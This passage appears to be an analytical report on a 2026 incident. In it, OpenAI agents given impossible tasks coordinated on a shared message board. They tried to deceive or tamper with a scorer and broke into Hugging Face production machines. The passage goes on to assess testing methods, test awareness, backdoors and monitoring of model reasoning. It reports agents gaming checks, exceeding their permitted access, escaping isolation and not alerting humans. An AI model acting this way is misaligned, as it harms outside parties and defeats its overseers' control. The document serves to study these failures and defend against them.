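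Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents with impossible tasks used an improvised message board in a shared software service to look for ways to cheat, and that the board eventually carried more than 70,000 messages and files.

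The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task. This would have earned them a perfect score, but they wrongly believed an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them for not using the intended flaw. So they started large joint projects to deceive or tamper with a check that did not exist. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

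The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. Of 100 agents that joined at its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer or its code. Many were also looking for answers, but the scorer seemed to be the main target for about 60 percent. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories between July 11 and 13.

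The agents recognized that this was outside their task. One reasoned that the task was impossible and added, "peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts occasionally changed what they did. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a hacked account. But more than 90 percent of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined the attack. A search of the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

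The agents' behavior fits the definition of misalignment better than the alternatives. Nobody attacked the agents or told them to break into Hugging Face, and an agent that recognizes a limit and crosses it has not simply made a mistake. OpenAI also calls the behavior misaligned, though it describes the circumstances as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents.

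"Rare" needs some qualification because, by OpenAI's own account, agents had been leaving one another notes during training since May, and one had already used someone else's exposed Hugging Face credential. Training sometimes rewarded such behavior. In one case, an agent broke into the place where a reference program was stored, copied the program and received credit for the task. OpenAI also found that agents probed beyond the permitted environment more often as one of the training runs behind the main model progressed.

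The independent investigation also has limits. OpenAI set the dates and could redact unpublished information, and the researchers could not query the main model. They relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. The investigation's scope did not include how the behavior arose in training, so the only evidence on that comes from OpenAI.

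### Which laboratory methods would have found it?

No laboratory could have tested the main model without OpenAI's cooperation. Even if OpenAI had shared it, much of the laboratories' published work would have been of little use. Lantern and Livermore's certificates deal with changes to an input, and nobody had changed these agents' inputs. Photon searches for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, but OpenAI had deliberately removed some of the safeguards, and the agents acted as they did without such prompts.

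The most relevant method is "limit discovery" on Livermore's Stormbreaker testbed, which makes a task harder until the agent fails. Testers could keep raising the difficulty until no honest solution existed, then record whether the agent admitted failure or went outside its limits. The incident suggests that this would have worked. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

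Stormbreaker's other method, changing one part of an agent's surroundings at a time, would also have been informative. OpenAI made a similar comparison after the incident. In preliminary experiments, giving the model a commercial product's instructions and software could reduce its tendency to break into outside systems to less than 1 percent of the earlier level. A laboratory might therefore have missed the problem if it tested only the product, and would have exaggerated the danger to customers if it tested only the bare model.

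Both methods would need to cover groups of agents. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would start a message board by itself. A thousand separate tests of single agents would have about a 90 percent chance of missing this. In a run of 20,000 agents that share a service, there is about an 86 percent chance that at least one would start a board, which all the others could then find. A supercomputer such as Frontier would help with a test of that size, but Photon's rate of 60,000 prompts an hour doesn't show how fast the test would run, because some of these agents worked for days.

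The laboratories' test ranges, such as Oak Ridge's cybersecurity range and its Cyberwheel emulator, could be realistic places to run such groups. Testers could add a simulated outside company and leave working credentials for it where an agent might find them. An agent that used them would reveal its misbehavior without harming anyone. CNAS recommends test environments like these, modeled on cyber ranges, for national security systems.

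OpenAI's test was also supposed to be isolated, but its agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in the shared service, so a range for such agents has to withstand attack from inside. Sandia's Smith and Ingram examine the software around a model as well as the model itself, and reviewers taking the same approach might have questioned a service that many agents could reach with the same credentials. Closing off that service would have prevented much of the damage, but it would not have shown what the agents were inclined to do. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

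Stormbreaker's approach, run with groups of agents in a sealed range, would probably have exposed the behavior. This judgment relies on hindsight and assumes that testers would have recorded rule-breaking as well as success, and that someone would have acted on the result. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, staff linked a security alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found and resumed testing on July 7, four days before the break-in.

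### When the model knows it is a test

Other skills from attack research would also apply to misalignment. CNAS recommends exercises in which a red team plays a misaligned model. The team gets the access the model would have, such as email or a code repository, and tries to do harm without setting off the safeguards. This tests whether the safeguards would hold, even if nobody has shown that the model is misaligned. Backdoor research is useful too. Anthropic's researchers trained models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared, and the models passed standard safety tests and kept the behavior through further safety training. A tester looking for the trigger faces much the same problem whether an enemy planted it or it arose in training.

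Unlike an image classifier, a language model may behave differently in a laboratory than it does elsewhere. CNAS reports that in some alignment evaluations, Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with under 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more.

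Running more tests cannot correct for a model's ability to recognize them. Suppose a model would break the rules in 10 percent of real tasks, but recognizes 80 percent of tests and always behaves well when it does. Testers would see it break the rules in only 2 percent of their runs. Running a million tests instead of a thousand would make that estimate more precise but bring it no closer to 10 percent. Making the tests harder to distinguish from real work would help more, which is a reason to value a realistic test range over a fast computer.

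The OpenAI agents are a more complicated case because they had identified their task as an evaluation and misbehaved partly for that reason, to satisfy the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found that agents frequently reasoned about evading automated checks but rarely about hiding from people. OpenAI says it has since deployed a system that reads models' written reasoning and would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

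This kind of monitoring depends on models continuing to write down what they intend. The usual remedy for an attack, more training against the failure, could undermine it. CNAS warns that training a model not to express bad intentions in its reasoning may hide the intentions instead of removing them. An agency that rejected any model whose reasoning looked suspicious would give developers a motive to train models this way.
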